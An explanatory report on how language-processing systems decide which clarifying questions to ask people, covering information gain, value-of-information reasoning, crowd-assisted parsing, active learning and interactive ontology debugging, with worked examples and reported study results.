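# How language-understanding systems choose questions to ask people, and how well the answers correct their errors

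## How a system can choose a question

A program that interprets language turns a person's words into something a computer can work with, such as the grammar of a sentence, a database query, a robot's movements, or a change to a piece of software. Words often allow several interpretations, and the program sometimes chooses the wrong one. It can lower that risk by asking a person. Researchers in spoken dialogue, machine learning, robotics and software engineering have studied how to choose such questions and how much the answers improve the result. Answering takes time and patience, and people get some answers wrong. Other ways to correct a program's errors include training it on more examples or leaving users to fix its mistakes.

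Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant, "Book a room for Friday's meeting with Sam." The user knows a Sam Ortiz and a Sam Lee, and has a meeting with each of them both this Friday and next Friday. The assistant could reply "Please rephrase that" or "Do you mean Sam Ortiz?" Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg, in *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems*, call a request to repeat or rephrase a whole utterance a generic question. A targeted question separates what the system has understood from what it still needs to settle. In their spoken example, one person asks when the problems with power started, the listener misses a word and asks "The problem with what?", and the first person answers "Power."

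Generic questions are common in spoken dialogue systems because they are easy to build. A system can respond to any failure with "Please rephrase" without locating the problem. The user then has to work out what went wrong, and a user who sees nothing odd in "Friday's meeting with Sam" may well repeat it.

Stoyanchev and colleagues wrote rules that turn a sentence with a misheard word into a targeted question. For 84 sentences, raters scored how much they would prefer the question to a request to repeat the whole sentence. The automatic questions averaged 3.37 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.32, a mild preference for targeted questions. Short questions of the form "Which plans?" averaged 4.00, but the five that began "What about" averaged 2.13, so a clumsy targeted question can be worse than "please repeat". The researchers had marked the misheard word in advance, so the rules did not have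 to find it, which is the hardest part of the job.

### Information, counted in bits

To compare targeted questions, a system needs a list of candidates, meaning the readings, facts, programs or intentions that are still possible, with a probability for each. Say the assistant's list is this:

- Sam Ortiz, this Friday: 0.4
- Sam Lee, this Friday: 0.3
- Sam Lee, next Friday: 0.2
- Sam Ortiz, next Friday: 0.1

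Entropy measures, in bits, how much uncertainty the list contains. With p(r) for the probability of reading r, and a sum over all the readings,

H = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

Entropy is zero when one reading has all the probability, and 2 bits when four readings are equally likely. Here it is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits.

An answer shifts the probabilities and so changes the entropy. The expected information gain of a question q is the average drop, computed before anyone asks it:

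EIG(q) = H − Σ P(a | q) H(a)

P(a | q) is the chance of getting answer a to question q, and H(a) is the entropy that remains after that answer. For example, the system could ask "Do you mean Sam Ortiz?" The chance of a "yes" is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A "yes" leaves the two Ortiz readings, now at 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. A "no" leaves the two Lee readings, at 0.6 and 0.4, with 0.97 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, down from 1.85 before the question, so asking it gains 1 bit.

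A yes/no question can gain at most one bit of information. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) compares choosing a question to tossing a coin. A fair coin gives a full bit, but a coin that lands heads 95% of the time gives little, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. Likewise, the assistant gains little from a question whose answer is nearly certain before it asks.

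| Question | Chance of a true "yes" | Gain if answers are always right | Gain if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Ortiz? | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Sam Ortiz, this Friday? | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| This Friday? | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Sam Ortiz, next Friday? | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

A cautious assistant might ask the person to confirm the most likely reading without calculating anything. In this example, that question yields an average of 0.97 bits of information, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes/no question. Asking about the least likely reading yields less than half a bit.

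Choosing the question with the highest immediate gain doesn't always lead to the shortest conversation. An assistant that starts with "Sam Ortiz?" always needs two questions to reach a single reading. An assistant that instead confirms the readings in order of probability needs one question 40% of the time, two 30% of the time and three the remaining 30%, an average of 1.9. The formula accounts only for the next question, and most practical systems do the same because looking further ahead multiplies the computation.

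The last column of the table allows for answer error. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) includes such errors in the formula by giving each possible answer a probability under each candidate, so a user who means Sam Ortiz might not say so. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer contains 0.47 bits of noise, and the best question yields 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. After a "yes" to "Sam Ortiz?", the two Ortiz readings have a combined probability of 0.9 and the Lee readings have 0.1. A later answer can still raise the probability of the Lee readings, which would be impossible if the system deleted every reading that an answer contradicted.

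The measure predates these systems. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's work on information to compare scientific experiments by how much people would learn from them. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied the idea to a learning program that chooses its own data. He noted that the calculation assumes the right hypothesis is on the list, a weakness shared by every method of this kind. If the user means a third Sam who isn't on the list, the assistant can choose its questions perfectly, get honest answers and still become confident in the wrong reading.

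### When information is worth nothing

Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but an assistant has a decision to reach. If any free room suits either Sam, the booking depends only on whether the user means this Friday or next Friday, and the assistant doesn't need Sam's surname to choose it.

The value of information captures this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for agents that run on large language models. Let U(r, a) be the usefulness, or utility, of action a when reading r is the true one. If the agent acts at once, it should take the action with the highest expected utility, and that utility is the value of its present beliefs:

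V = maxₐ Σ p(r) U(r, a)

A question is worth the average value after the answer, minus the value now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(y) − V

V(y) is the value of acting on what the agent believes after hearing answer y. The agent subtracts a penalty c from each question's value for bothering the user. If the best question still has a positive net value, the agent asks it. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

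A correct booking counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Without asking, the assistant books this Friday and is right with probability 0.7. The question "Sam Ortiz?" gains a full bit, but this Friday has probability 0.8 after "yes" and 0.6 after "no". The assistant therefore books this Friday either way and is still right with probability 0.7 on average, so the question is worth nothing. "This Friday?" gains less information but is worth 0.3, because the answer makes the booking certain to be right. Asking about the least likely reading gains the least information of any question in the table, but it is worth 0.1 because a "yes" would change the booking. Asking about the most likely reading is worth nothing.

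Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that the value of a question equals its expected information gain if the costs are zero and the reward for doing the task well is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the true reading. A rational assistant would therefore choose questions to maximise information if its only task were to be sure of what the person meant.

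One experiment tested whether the method of choosing questions matters by comparing a system called REVOIR with a variant that chooses questions for information gain. The two systems were otherwise built the same way. Both answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user, a language model that knew the intended meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after asking 5.6 clarifying questions per conversation. The variant asked up to nine and stayed just under 0.54. REVOIR's main advantage was that it needed fewer questions, since the scores differed only slightly.

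Dong and colleagues compared the value rule with agents that ask until their confidence passes a threshold and agents that ask a fixed number of questions. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, so the same uncertainty justified more questions in the medical game. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the value rule beat the best-tuned alternative by up to 1.36 points at each of the three lowest penalties per question, but lost at the two highest. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked anything scored 0, so it was still asking questions that weren't worth the penalty. The rule depends on probabilities that the language model supplies, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diseases than for animals.

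The paper describes its method as parameter-free. Nobody has to set the threshold by hand, but somebody still has to decide how bad a wrong booking is compared with an interruption.

### Simpler rules

Many systems avoid the full calculation by splitting in half, which means picking the question that divides the candidates most evenly by number, ignoring their probabilities. If all candidates are equally likely, this is the same as maximising information, as *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains for guessing games. In the Sam example, the rule ranks "Sam Ortiz?" and "This Friday?" equally, because both split the four readings two and two. Rodler (2018), in *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging*, analysed a family of such measures and worked out which ones always lead to the same choice.

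Uncertainty sampling is a rule for choosing which of many items to ask about, rather than which question to ask about one item. The system asks about the item for which its model's prediction is least certain. For a yes/no category, that is the item whose estimated probability of "yes" is closest to 0.5.

A system can also ask only about facts that could change what it does next for the current request. This is the value idea without the probabilities. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds 43 planning tasks on it, such as routing vehicles and rostering staff, in which an operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. For each fact, an optimisation program computes how much even the safest plan might lose if the agent does not know whether the fact holds. In a candy-blending task, asking about the price of maltose is useful because the true price changes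 the best recipe. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it is worth nothing.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that matter with "twins", facts of the same form that sound equally important but change nothing. For example, the fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the routes, but its twin, that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, does not. Of the four language models they tested, one hardly asked any questions. The other three asked regularly and, before submitting a first plan, learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the large tasks this difference disappeared, even though the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked more than eleven questions per task. When the models received every hidden fact at the start, their first plans were far better,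 so for most of them the problem was finding the facts. A simulated operator, fitted to 79 sessions with real people, answered the questions.

The same benchmark shows that valuing questions one at a time can make each look worthless even when the set is valuable. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but it matters once the agent has learned the other hidden facts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has the same limitation.

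### Asking for this request, or for later ones

The questions so far have been clarifications, which help the system carry out the current request. A system can also ask questions to improve its model. If the assistant can learn, asking "Sam Ortiz?" is somewhat useful again. The room is the same either way, but the answer is evidence about whom this user usually means by "Sam". A robot might even ask about objects unrelated to its current command.

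Active learning means asking questions to improve a model. It is usually compared with passive training, in which people label examples that the model did not choose. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, to improve on passive training. Its classifier sorted Associated Press headlines into ten categories, such as savings bonds or Burma. For each category, it started with three examples. In each of 249 rounds, it picked the four headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the category was closest to 0.5, looked up their labels and trained again. With fewer than 1,000 labels, it usually matched classifiers trained on 100,000 or more random headlines, and in some cases it needed 500 times fewer labels.

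The experiment favoured the chosen examples in two ways. First, each category covered less than half a percent of headlines, so a random thousand gave the classifier almost nothing to learn from. Second, in six of the ten categories the small chosen sample beat the full training set of 319,463 headlines, which should not happen if the classifier uses its data well. Lewis and Gale suspected that the cause was their method of selecting words as features, and they advised caution in comparing small chosen samples with huge random ones.

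A person searching for articles wants to see the likeliest matches, so a search system that asks for feedback naturally asks about those. Lewis and Gale also trained classifiers this way, and these did worse than the ones trained on uncertain headlines in all ten categories, though in one category neither method worked well. For Burma, the score that combines completeness and accuracy (1 is perfect) was 0.65 with uncertain headlines and 0.20 with the likeliest matches. Lewis and Gale noted that a search system has to balance the texts most useful to its user against the texts it would learn most from.

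### Users who correct without being asked

Another alternative to asking is the unrestricted edit, in which the system acts and the user corrects any mistake they notice without being asked. An edit can also fix errors that no question would have uncovered, such as when the user meant a third Sam who was missing from the system's list.

The value calculation can include the user's corrections. Suppose answering a question reduces the value of the result by 0.1, and making a correction does the same. If the assistant asks "This Friday?" before booking, the result is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it books this Friday without asking, it is right 70% of the time and the user corrects the rest, so the expected value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Booking first is better because the user usually doesn't have to do anything. But if the user misses half of the errors, the value of booking first falls to about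 0.84. Asking becomes the better choice once the user catches fewer than roughly three in four wrong bookings.

REVOIR makes this comparison before each move by simulating the corrections that a user might give. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct answers, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation to reach a correctness score of 0.57. The information-seeking variant needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. Among the methods they compared both with and without corrections, only REVOIR made fewer total demands on the user when corrections were allowed. However, their simulated user had the intended meaning written in its instructions and checked each answer against it. A real user can reject an answer about the wrong year or film only if the answer makes clear which year or film it covers.

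## A sentence parser that asks crowd workers who did what

REVOIR's questions went to a simulated user. In *Human-in-the-Loop Parsing*, He, Michael and colleagues (2016) instead had crowd workers answer questions from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The workers earned six cents an answer and needed no training in grammar.

A parser links each word to the words it depends on. Each link is called a dependency. For a verb, the parser has to find the subject, which names who or what does the action, and often an object. The place where a phrase links is called its attachment, and grammar often allows more than one. In "He stopped Godzilla with the laser", an example from *Generating Disambiguating Paraphrases for Structurally Ambiguous Sentences* (Duan, Hill and White, 2016), the laser may be the weapon or something Godzilla is carrying.

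He et al. took their first example from the opening sentence of their paper, which says that a parser can improve "by posing simple questions to non-experts". The grammar allows two subjects for "posing" in that sentence, "a parser" and "this paper". If a parser can't determine which is correct, it can ask "What would pose something?" and offer both as answers. Any fluent speaker will pick "a parser", which tells the system how to attach the phrase.

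### From a hundred parses to one question

The parser used Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which gives every word a category that states what the word combines with. The category of "put", for instance, takes a subject, an object and a prepositional phrase. Clark (2021), in *Something Old, Something New*, counts about 1,300 such categories in one English grammar, compared with about 50 ordinary part-of-speech tags. The extra detail already settles many attachments. For example, "with" has one category when it modifies a noun and another when it modifies a verb.

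A verb's category lists its subject and objects, so a program can turn each of these dependencies into a question and an answer. From a parse of "I want to eat the pizza you put on the table", it produces "What did something put?" with the answer "the pizza". The program replaces the other nouns with "something" because a wrong parse could otherwise produce questions such as "What did the pizza put something on?"

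The system does this for the 100 highest-scoring parses of a sentence. It then merges questions that have the same verb, category and wording, and lists their different answers as options. The score of each question or answer is the sum of the scores of all the parses that produced it. For example, if parses with 70% of the total score make "a parser" the subject of "pose" and the rest make "this paper" the subject, the question gets the full score, "a parser" gets 70% of it, and "this paper" gets 30%.

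The system drops any question or answer whose score falls below a threshold, and then any question that has only one answer left. The remaining questions probably make sense and have uncertain answers. The system asks all of them, without ranking them or calculating their expected information gain.

The parser asks only about the subjects and objects of verbs. Prepositional phrases, such as "with the laser", also cause many parsing errors. He and colleagues tried several ways of asking about them but gave up because the workers disagreed too much with one another and the reference parses were inconsistent.

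Five workers on CrowdFlower answered each question. They saw the sentence and the options, and could choose several options or "None of the above". One item in five was a test with a known answer, and workers who got too many of these wrong could not continue. In one sentence, a company called Temple said that another company's plan raised various issues "but didn't elaborate". Asked "What didn't elaborate?", four workers chose Temple and one chose the plan.

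The parser then analyses the sentence again, with penalties for parses that contradict the workers:

- If at least three workers chose an answer, every parse without that dependency loses 2.0 points.
- If nobody chose an answer, every parse with that dependency loses 1.5 points.
- If at least three chose "None of the above", every parse that gives the verb the category behind the question loses 1.0 point.

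The last rule uses workers' rejections of questions as evidence. He and colleagues checked 50 questions that more than one worker had rejected, and 31 came from a wrong category or had no right answer among the options. A penalty does not rule a parse out, so a parse that the parser strongly prefers can survive a few wrong votes.

### A gain of 0.2 points

Researchers score a parser against a gold parse, the analysis that human annotators have marked as correct. Precision (P) is the share of the parser's dependencies that are in the gold parse, and recall (R) is the share of the gold parse's dependencies that the parser found. F1 combines the two:

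F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the gold parse has 20 dependencies and the parser proposes 19, of which 17 are right, precision is 89.5%, recall is 85% and F1 is 87.2. The newswire sentences and their gold parses came from CCGbank, a standard collection, and the biomedical ones came from another collection, Bioinfer.

| Text | Sentences | Sentences with a question | Questions | F1 without answers | F1 with answers |
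|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire, development set | 1,913 | 1,155 | 1,904 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| Newswire, test set | 2,407 | 1,460 | 2,511 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| Biomedical | 500 | 360 | 680 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

He and colleagues wrote their question rules and chose the penalties using the newswire development set, so the test set is the fairer measure. They suggest that lower agreement among workers may also explain the smaller gain on the test set. All five workers gave identical answers to 40% of the test-set questions, compared with 48% on the development set.

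The parser changed its analysis of only 10% of the test sentences. On those, F1 rose from 84.2 to 85.9, a reduction in error of about a ninth. Across all the test sentences, the gain is roughly 0.2 points.

He and colleagues report an average of 1.7 questions for each sentence that had any, or about one per sentence over the whole test set. Five in six of the sentences with questions kept their original parse. Each question cost about 46 cents, including the test items and the platform's fee, so the whole test set cost about $1,150, or nearly $5 for each sentence whose parse changed.

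The experiment compared the parser only with the same parser working alone. Nobody tried random questions or spent the same money on fully annotated training sentences, so the results don't show whether choosing questions this way was worthwhile. Better models later improved accuracy far more than these answers had. By 2021, Clark had reached almost 93 on the CCGbank task, nearly five points above the 2016 parser. That parser was built on language models pretrained on large amounts of text and didn't ask people any questions.

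### Five workers agree, and the gold parse disagrees

One newswire sentence begins "Kalipharma is a New Jersey-based pharmaceuticals concern that sells products". The system asked five workers "What sells something?" and offered the answers "Kalipharma" and "a New Jersey-based pharmaceuticals concern". All five chose "Kalipharma". Their answer was factually true, since Kalipharma is the concern. But "that sells products" modifies "concern", so the subject of "sells" in the gold parse is the longer phrase.

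The correct parse loses 2.0 points for leaving out the Kalipharma dependency, which five workers chose, and another 1.5 for including the longer phrase, which nobody chose. The parser can still get the sentence right only if it originally scored the correct parse more than 3.5 points above the parse that matches the workers' answers.

Asking more people does not help here, because the workers who chose Kalipharma all answered a question about meaning, and the system treated their answers as statements about grammar. If each worker instead made a random mistake one time in ten, a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. When workers all interpret the question the same way, they are likely to vote unanimously for the wrong dependency, which looks just like strong evidence.

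He and colleagues found the same pattern with pronouns. When one clause contains "the price" and the next replaces it with "it", workers often name the price as the subject of the second verb, although the grammatical subject is "it". For this case, they wrote a rule that accepts a parse containing either dependency, but they did not use it on the biomedical text, where it helped less.

Sometimes the workers' answer is more useful than CCGbank's analysis. Another sentence says that a company lacks "the capital needed to build the business". When asked what would build something, four workers chose the company and one chose the capital. CCGbank's analysis does not identify the company as the builder. He and colleagues proposed using such answers to extend existing collections of parses, although these answers counted against the parser in their own scoring.

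Julian Michael, who co-wrote the paper, later blamed this mismatch for the disappointing result. *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (Michael, 2023) describes the gain as "only a small improvement" and calls the conflict between meaning and syntax a core challenge. The method had assumed that each answer corresponds to exactly one dependency, which Michael concludes was too strong. The explanation is plausible, but neither paper reports how many answers went wrong this way. The mismatch also cannot be the only cause, because the questions left out prepositional phrases and most of the answers changed nothing.

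Michael and others went on to collect questions and answers without converting them into parses. In one project, workers wrote any questions they liked about a sentence. The results were rich, but covering everything in a sentence took many workers, and the free-form questions were hard for other programs to use. A later project limited workers to a small set of question patterns, used software to suggest completions, and gathered annotations for more than 64,000 sentences. Michael concluded that questions should be constrained enough to get complete answers, but not so much that they stop being natural.

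Another way round the mismatch is to let people's choices define the right answer. *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026) does this for Arabic. Annotators read 1,000 sentences and chose between two candidate readings, usually one that attaches a phrase to the verb and one that attaches it to a nearby noun. Their choices replaced the labels in existing collections as the reference, so a system is not penalized for agreeing with readers. However, annotators choosing between two readings cannot record a third. This matters in practice. When Duan and colleagues compared pairs of parses for 1,030 English sentences, they judged neither parse better in 18% of cases. Systems that write database queries can instead ask people about a query's result, but a parse has no result to show them.

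### Answers that train the parser

He and colleagues used each answer only to re-parse the sentence it was about. In their survey *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021) write that retraining on the workers' feedback improved the parser significantly, but the 2016 paper leaves retraining to future work. In active-learning terms, all its questions were clarifications, and the answers did not help the parser with later sentences.

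Duan and colleagues did retrain a parser on crowd workers' answers, and they asked about prepositional phrases too. Their system takes the parser's first choice and the next parse that has a meaningful difference in attachment, and writes a new sentence for each reading. For the Godzilla example, these are "With the laser, he stopped Godzilla" and "Godzilla with the laser was stopped by him". Workers choose the one closer in meaning to the original, so they don't have to think about subjects or attachments. When the system can produce only one clear rewording, workers judge whether it means the same as the original.

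The sentences came from Wikipedia articles on prehistoric reptiles and American college football. The workers' majority answer matched the researchers' judgement 68% of the time. This fell to 60% when the parser's first choice was wrong, the cases where an answer could correct it. Duan and colleagues examined 43 sentences on which the workers were unanimous and wrong, and traced 29 of these errors to rewordings that were clumsy or failed to separate the two meanings. Workers also tended to prefer the rewording that looked more like the original sentence.

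Even so, the retrained parser ranked the right attachment above the wrong one in 74.9% of the disputed reptile sentences, up from 70.1%. On football, the figure rose from 66.8% to 71.7%, but that could be chance because there were only 226 sentences. Duan and colleagues did not, for comparison, retrain the parser on its own guesses for the same sentences, so part of the gain may come from extra text on the subject rather than from the workers' answers.

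Experts can label dependencies directly, so no one has to translate answers about meaning into grammar. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2023), in *Data-efficient Active Learning for Structured Prediction with Partial Annotation and Self-Training*, tested a method that asks annotators to label only the links in a sentence that the parser is unsure about. It measures doubt by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and it asks for a smaller share of the links as the parser improves. Across parsing and three other tasks, this worked about as well as labelling every link in the same sentences. The study simulated annotators using existing gold labels, so they never made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a person who labels one link may still have to read the whole sentence. The same is true of a crowd worker who answers one question about a verb.

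An expert who reads the whole sentence anyway might as well correct all of it. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, did this for 160 household inventories that notaries in Marseille wrote between 1258 and 1446, in Latin mixed with Occitan, the local language. The best of five existing Latin parsers had a labelled attachment score of only 0.62 on these texts, meaning roughly that it linked 62% of words to the right word with the right label.

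Pizzorno started with a model trained on Thomas Aquinas and related authors, which scored 0.48 but analysed word forms best. In each of nine rounds, the current model analysed about 200 new sentences, Pizzorno corrected every error, and a new model was trained on all the corrections so far. In this report's terms, the corrections were unrestricted edits.

| After round | Corrected sentences | Hours so far | Labelled attachment score |
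|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 204 | 8.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1,004 | 24.3 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1,604 | 31.6 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1,804 | 33.2 | 0.92 |

The time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. The share of words whose link or label Pizzorno had to change fell from 54% in the first round to between 14% and 18% from the fifth round on. Pizzorno recommends this share as an easy signal of when to stop, but it is a rough one. It stayed flat while the model's score on the test sentences rose from 0.72 to 0.92. In the last round Pizzorno changed 18% of the words, although the model that had analysed them scored 0.92, which would suggest about 8%.

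The inventories suit the method unusually well. Almost nine in ten sentences begin with the word *item*, and the ten most common sentence patterns cover 44% of the collection, so the parser can learn a lot from a small sample. The two largest jumps after the first round, in rounds 6 and 8, came when Pizzorno also rebuilt the numerical word representations that the models take as input, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement. Pizzorno made both the answers and the gold parses, so there was no mismatch between them. Pizzorno estimates that a second expert might judge about a third of the final model's remaining errors differently.

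The study compared the parser with the five existing parsers and with its own earlier rounds, but did not compare correcting the parser's output with targeted questions, active learning or annotation from scratch. Pizzorno drew the sentences at random, keeping only the mix of sentence lengths fixed, rather than using the parser's uncertainty to choose them. Pizzorno suggests repeating the nine rounds with uncertainty sampling, but doubts that it would save much time, since halving the number of sentences in a batch at the final speed saves less than an hour. The early rounds were slower, however, and if better-chosen sentences had brought the parser to its final score after five rounds, they would have saved about nine of the 33 hours.

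## A knowledge-base debugger that asks which statements are true

The crowd workers in the parser experiment answered easy questions, but the parser sometimes misinterpreted their answers. With questions about an ontology, each answer has an exact logical meaning, but people can find the questions hard to understand.

An ontology is a set of logical statements about a domain, such as "every student is a university member". A program called a reasoner draws conclusions from the statements, so one wrong statement can produce many false conclusions. Some medical ontologies have hundreds of thousands of terms. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* explains that errors get in because many people edit the same ontology, software generates parts of it, and nobody can keep in mind everything the statements jointly imply.

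### One false conclusion, four suspects

Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019), in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, explain the problem with four statements:

1. Every A is a B.
2. Every B is a C.
3. Every C is a D.
4. Every D is an R.

The ontology also says that w is an A. The reasoner follows the chain and concludes that w is an R, but the ontology's maintainer knows that this must not follow. For example, let A be mathematics students, B students, C university members, D employees and R members of the staff pension scheme, and let w be John, who studies mathematics and has no staff pension. The third statement is wrong, because not every university member is an employee.

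The reasoner cannot determine this by itself. Deleting any one of the four statements breaks the chain and removes the false conclusion, so there are four candidate repairs, each of which leaves a different ontology. Without the first statement, the reasoner can no longer conclude that John is a student, but without the third it still concludes that he is a student and a university member.

Asking "Is w a C?" halves the list of suspect statements. If the answer is yes, the error is in the third or fourth statement, between C and R. If the answer is no, it is in the first or second, between A and C. One more question always identifies the wrong statement. In John's case, the debugger asks whether he is a university member (yes) and then whether he is an employee (no), which leaves only the third statement. The user can answer these questions about John without studying the chain.

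Real ontologies have far more candidates. One about transport has 1,300 statements and 1,782 candidate repairs, each of which changes between six and nine statements. Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues (2011), in *Interactive ontology debugging*, describe how a debugger finds its questions:

1. It looks for conflicts, which are the smallest groups of statements that together produce a contradiction or a false conclusion. A candidate repair must change at least one statement in every conflict.
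2. It lists the most probable candidates, up to nine in their tests.
3. It goes through the ways of dividing these candidates into groups, at most 512 for nine candidates. For each, it looks for a conclusion that follows under every repair in one group and that some of the other repairs rule out.
4. It asks the best question it has found, drops the candidates that contradict the answer, and starts again.

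One answer often rules out more candidates than the nine listed, because every later candidate must also fit that answer. On the transport ontology, a few questions ruled out hundreds of candidates.

The debugger searches only for the smallest change that removes the known faults. If the first and third statements were both wrong, it might identify only the first as wrong and stop, because the false conclusion about John would be gone. The third would remain until another fact exposed it. The method also cannot write a missing statement. It can show that "every university member is an employee" is wrong, but a person has to decide what to put in its place.

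### Halving the list or weighing it

Splitting the list in half makes sense if all the candidates are equally likely. Often they are not. Suppose that the first statement is wrong with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Asking "Is w a B?" first then gives a "no" 70% of the time, and the search is over after one question. After a "yes", the debugger asks "Is w a C?", which ends the search if the second statement is wrong. Otherwise it needs a third question. The average is

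0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5

Starting with the halving question, "Is w a C?", always takes two questions. The entropy strategy asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Here it makes the better choice, "Is w a B?", which gains 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 for "Is w a C?". If the other three statements are equally likely to be wrong, asking about B first saves questions on average only when the first statement has a probability above 0.4 of being wrong, and the entropy strategy switches to asking about B at exactly that probability.

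In the worst case, though, when the third or fourth statement is wrong, starting with B takes three questions instead of two. If the debugger is mistaken to suspect the first statement, and all four are equally likely to be wrong, it takes 2.25 questions on average.

The debugger's probabilities come from the kinds of mistakes that people make in logic. Authors of ontologies often confuse "some" with "only", for example. "Every department offers only courses" forbids a department to offer anything else, which the author may not have intended. In one illustration, Shchekotykhin and colleagues give each "some" in a statement a 5% chance of being wrong, each "not" 1%, and each "and" or "is a" 0.1%. A statement with two "somes", one "not", one "and" and one "is a" is then wrong with probability

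1 − 0.95² × 0.99 × 0.999² ≈ 0.11

The probability of a candidate repair follows from multiplying the chances that its own statements are wrong and that all the others are right.

Shchekotykhin and Friedrich (2010), in *Query strategy for sequential ontology debugging*, compared the two strategies on six real ontologies. They did 20 runs per ontology. In each run, they picked one candidate repair at random as the true one, and a program answered the debugger's questions accordingly.

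| Ontology | Statements | Candidate repairs | Average questions, split-in-half | Average questions, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 114 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Earth science | 2,579 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| University | 50 | 90 | 8 | 4 |
| Biology | 596 | 147 | 8 | 5 |
| Economy | 1,781 | 864 | 11 | 6 |
| Transport | 1,300 | 1,782 | 12 | 7 |

Better questions explain only part of the difference. The entropy strategy can also stop as soon as one repair reaches 95% probability, whereas split-in-half doesn't use probabilities and must continue until it has no questions left. Seven yes/no answers can distinguish at most 128 repairs, so to average seven questions on repairs drawn at random from 1,782, the debugger must often have stopped while other repairs were still possible. Shchekotykhin and Friedrich report how many questions it asked, but not how often it stopped at the wrong repair.

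In another test, the researchers planted errors in working ontologies. The entropy strategy needed less than half as many questions as the split-in-half strategy or random questioning when the true repair changed two statements. However, the researchers gave the debugger the same error probabilities they had used to plant the errors, which no real debugger would have.

The 2011 study tested how the strategies perform when the debugger's initial probabilities are misleading. It grouped true repairs by whether the debugger had initially rated them likely, middling or unlikely. On the economy ontology, with likely repairs and probabilities concentrated on a few kinds of error, the entropy strategy needed 3.2 questions on average and split-in-half needed 7.9. With unlikely repairs, this advantage mostly disappeared. On the university ontology it reversed, and the entropy strategy needed nine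 to ten questions while split-in-half needed about seven. A long session gives the debugger more chances to correct misleading probabilities, because every answer updates them. On the transport ontology, the entropy strategy stayed slightly ahead even with unlikely repairs.

The method also worked on an ontology of more than 33,000 statements. The debugger found the planted errors after an average of five questions, even when its initial probabilities were poor, and used about three minutes of computing. But in all these simulations, a program that knew the true repair answered the questions and never made a mistake.

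### Answering questions or writing tests

Rodler and colleagues studied whether the method helps people, using OntoDebug, a debugger built into the popular ontology editor Protégé. Users can write their own test cases, which are statements that must follow from the corrected ontology (positive) or must not (negative). OntoDebug can also come up with the statements and ask users about them, and each answer becomes a test case.

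In their first study, 29 computer science students at the University of Klagenfurt wrote test cases instead of answering questions. Each student received an ontology about either a university or an IT centre, with five planted errors and more than 150 candidate repairs, and a written description of the correct ontology. The students watched the list of candidates shrink as they added test cases, then marked the repair they thought was right. On average they found 77% of the errors, but only ten of the 29 found all five.

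For 14 of the 29 students, the researchers kept the true repair among the top three on the screen. This did not help, as five of the 14 found it and so did five of the other 15. Ten of the 14 went on writing test cases until only one candidate was left, although the instructions told them to mark the true repair as soon as they saw it. A list of candidates is apparently of little use to people who don't recognise the right one, which supports asking them about the domain instead.

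In the main study, 23 students with better training each debugged both ontologies, one by answering questions and the other by writing test cases. The researchers randomized the order and the pairing. The ontologies were about 20% larger than before, and each had more than 1,000 candidate repairs. OntoDebug chose its questions with the entropy strategy.

| Average per session | Answering questions | Writing test cases |
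|---|---|---|
| Time | 24.9 minutes | 34.0 minutes |
| Mouse clicks | 64 | 139 |
| Questions answered or test cases written | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Time for each question or test case | about 1 min 30 s | about 2 min 20 s |
| Planted errors found | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Students who found all the errors | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |

The questions reduced the students' time and clicks by a statistically significant amount, but the difference in errors found was not significant.

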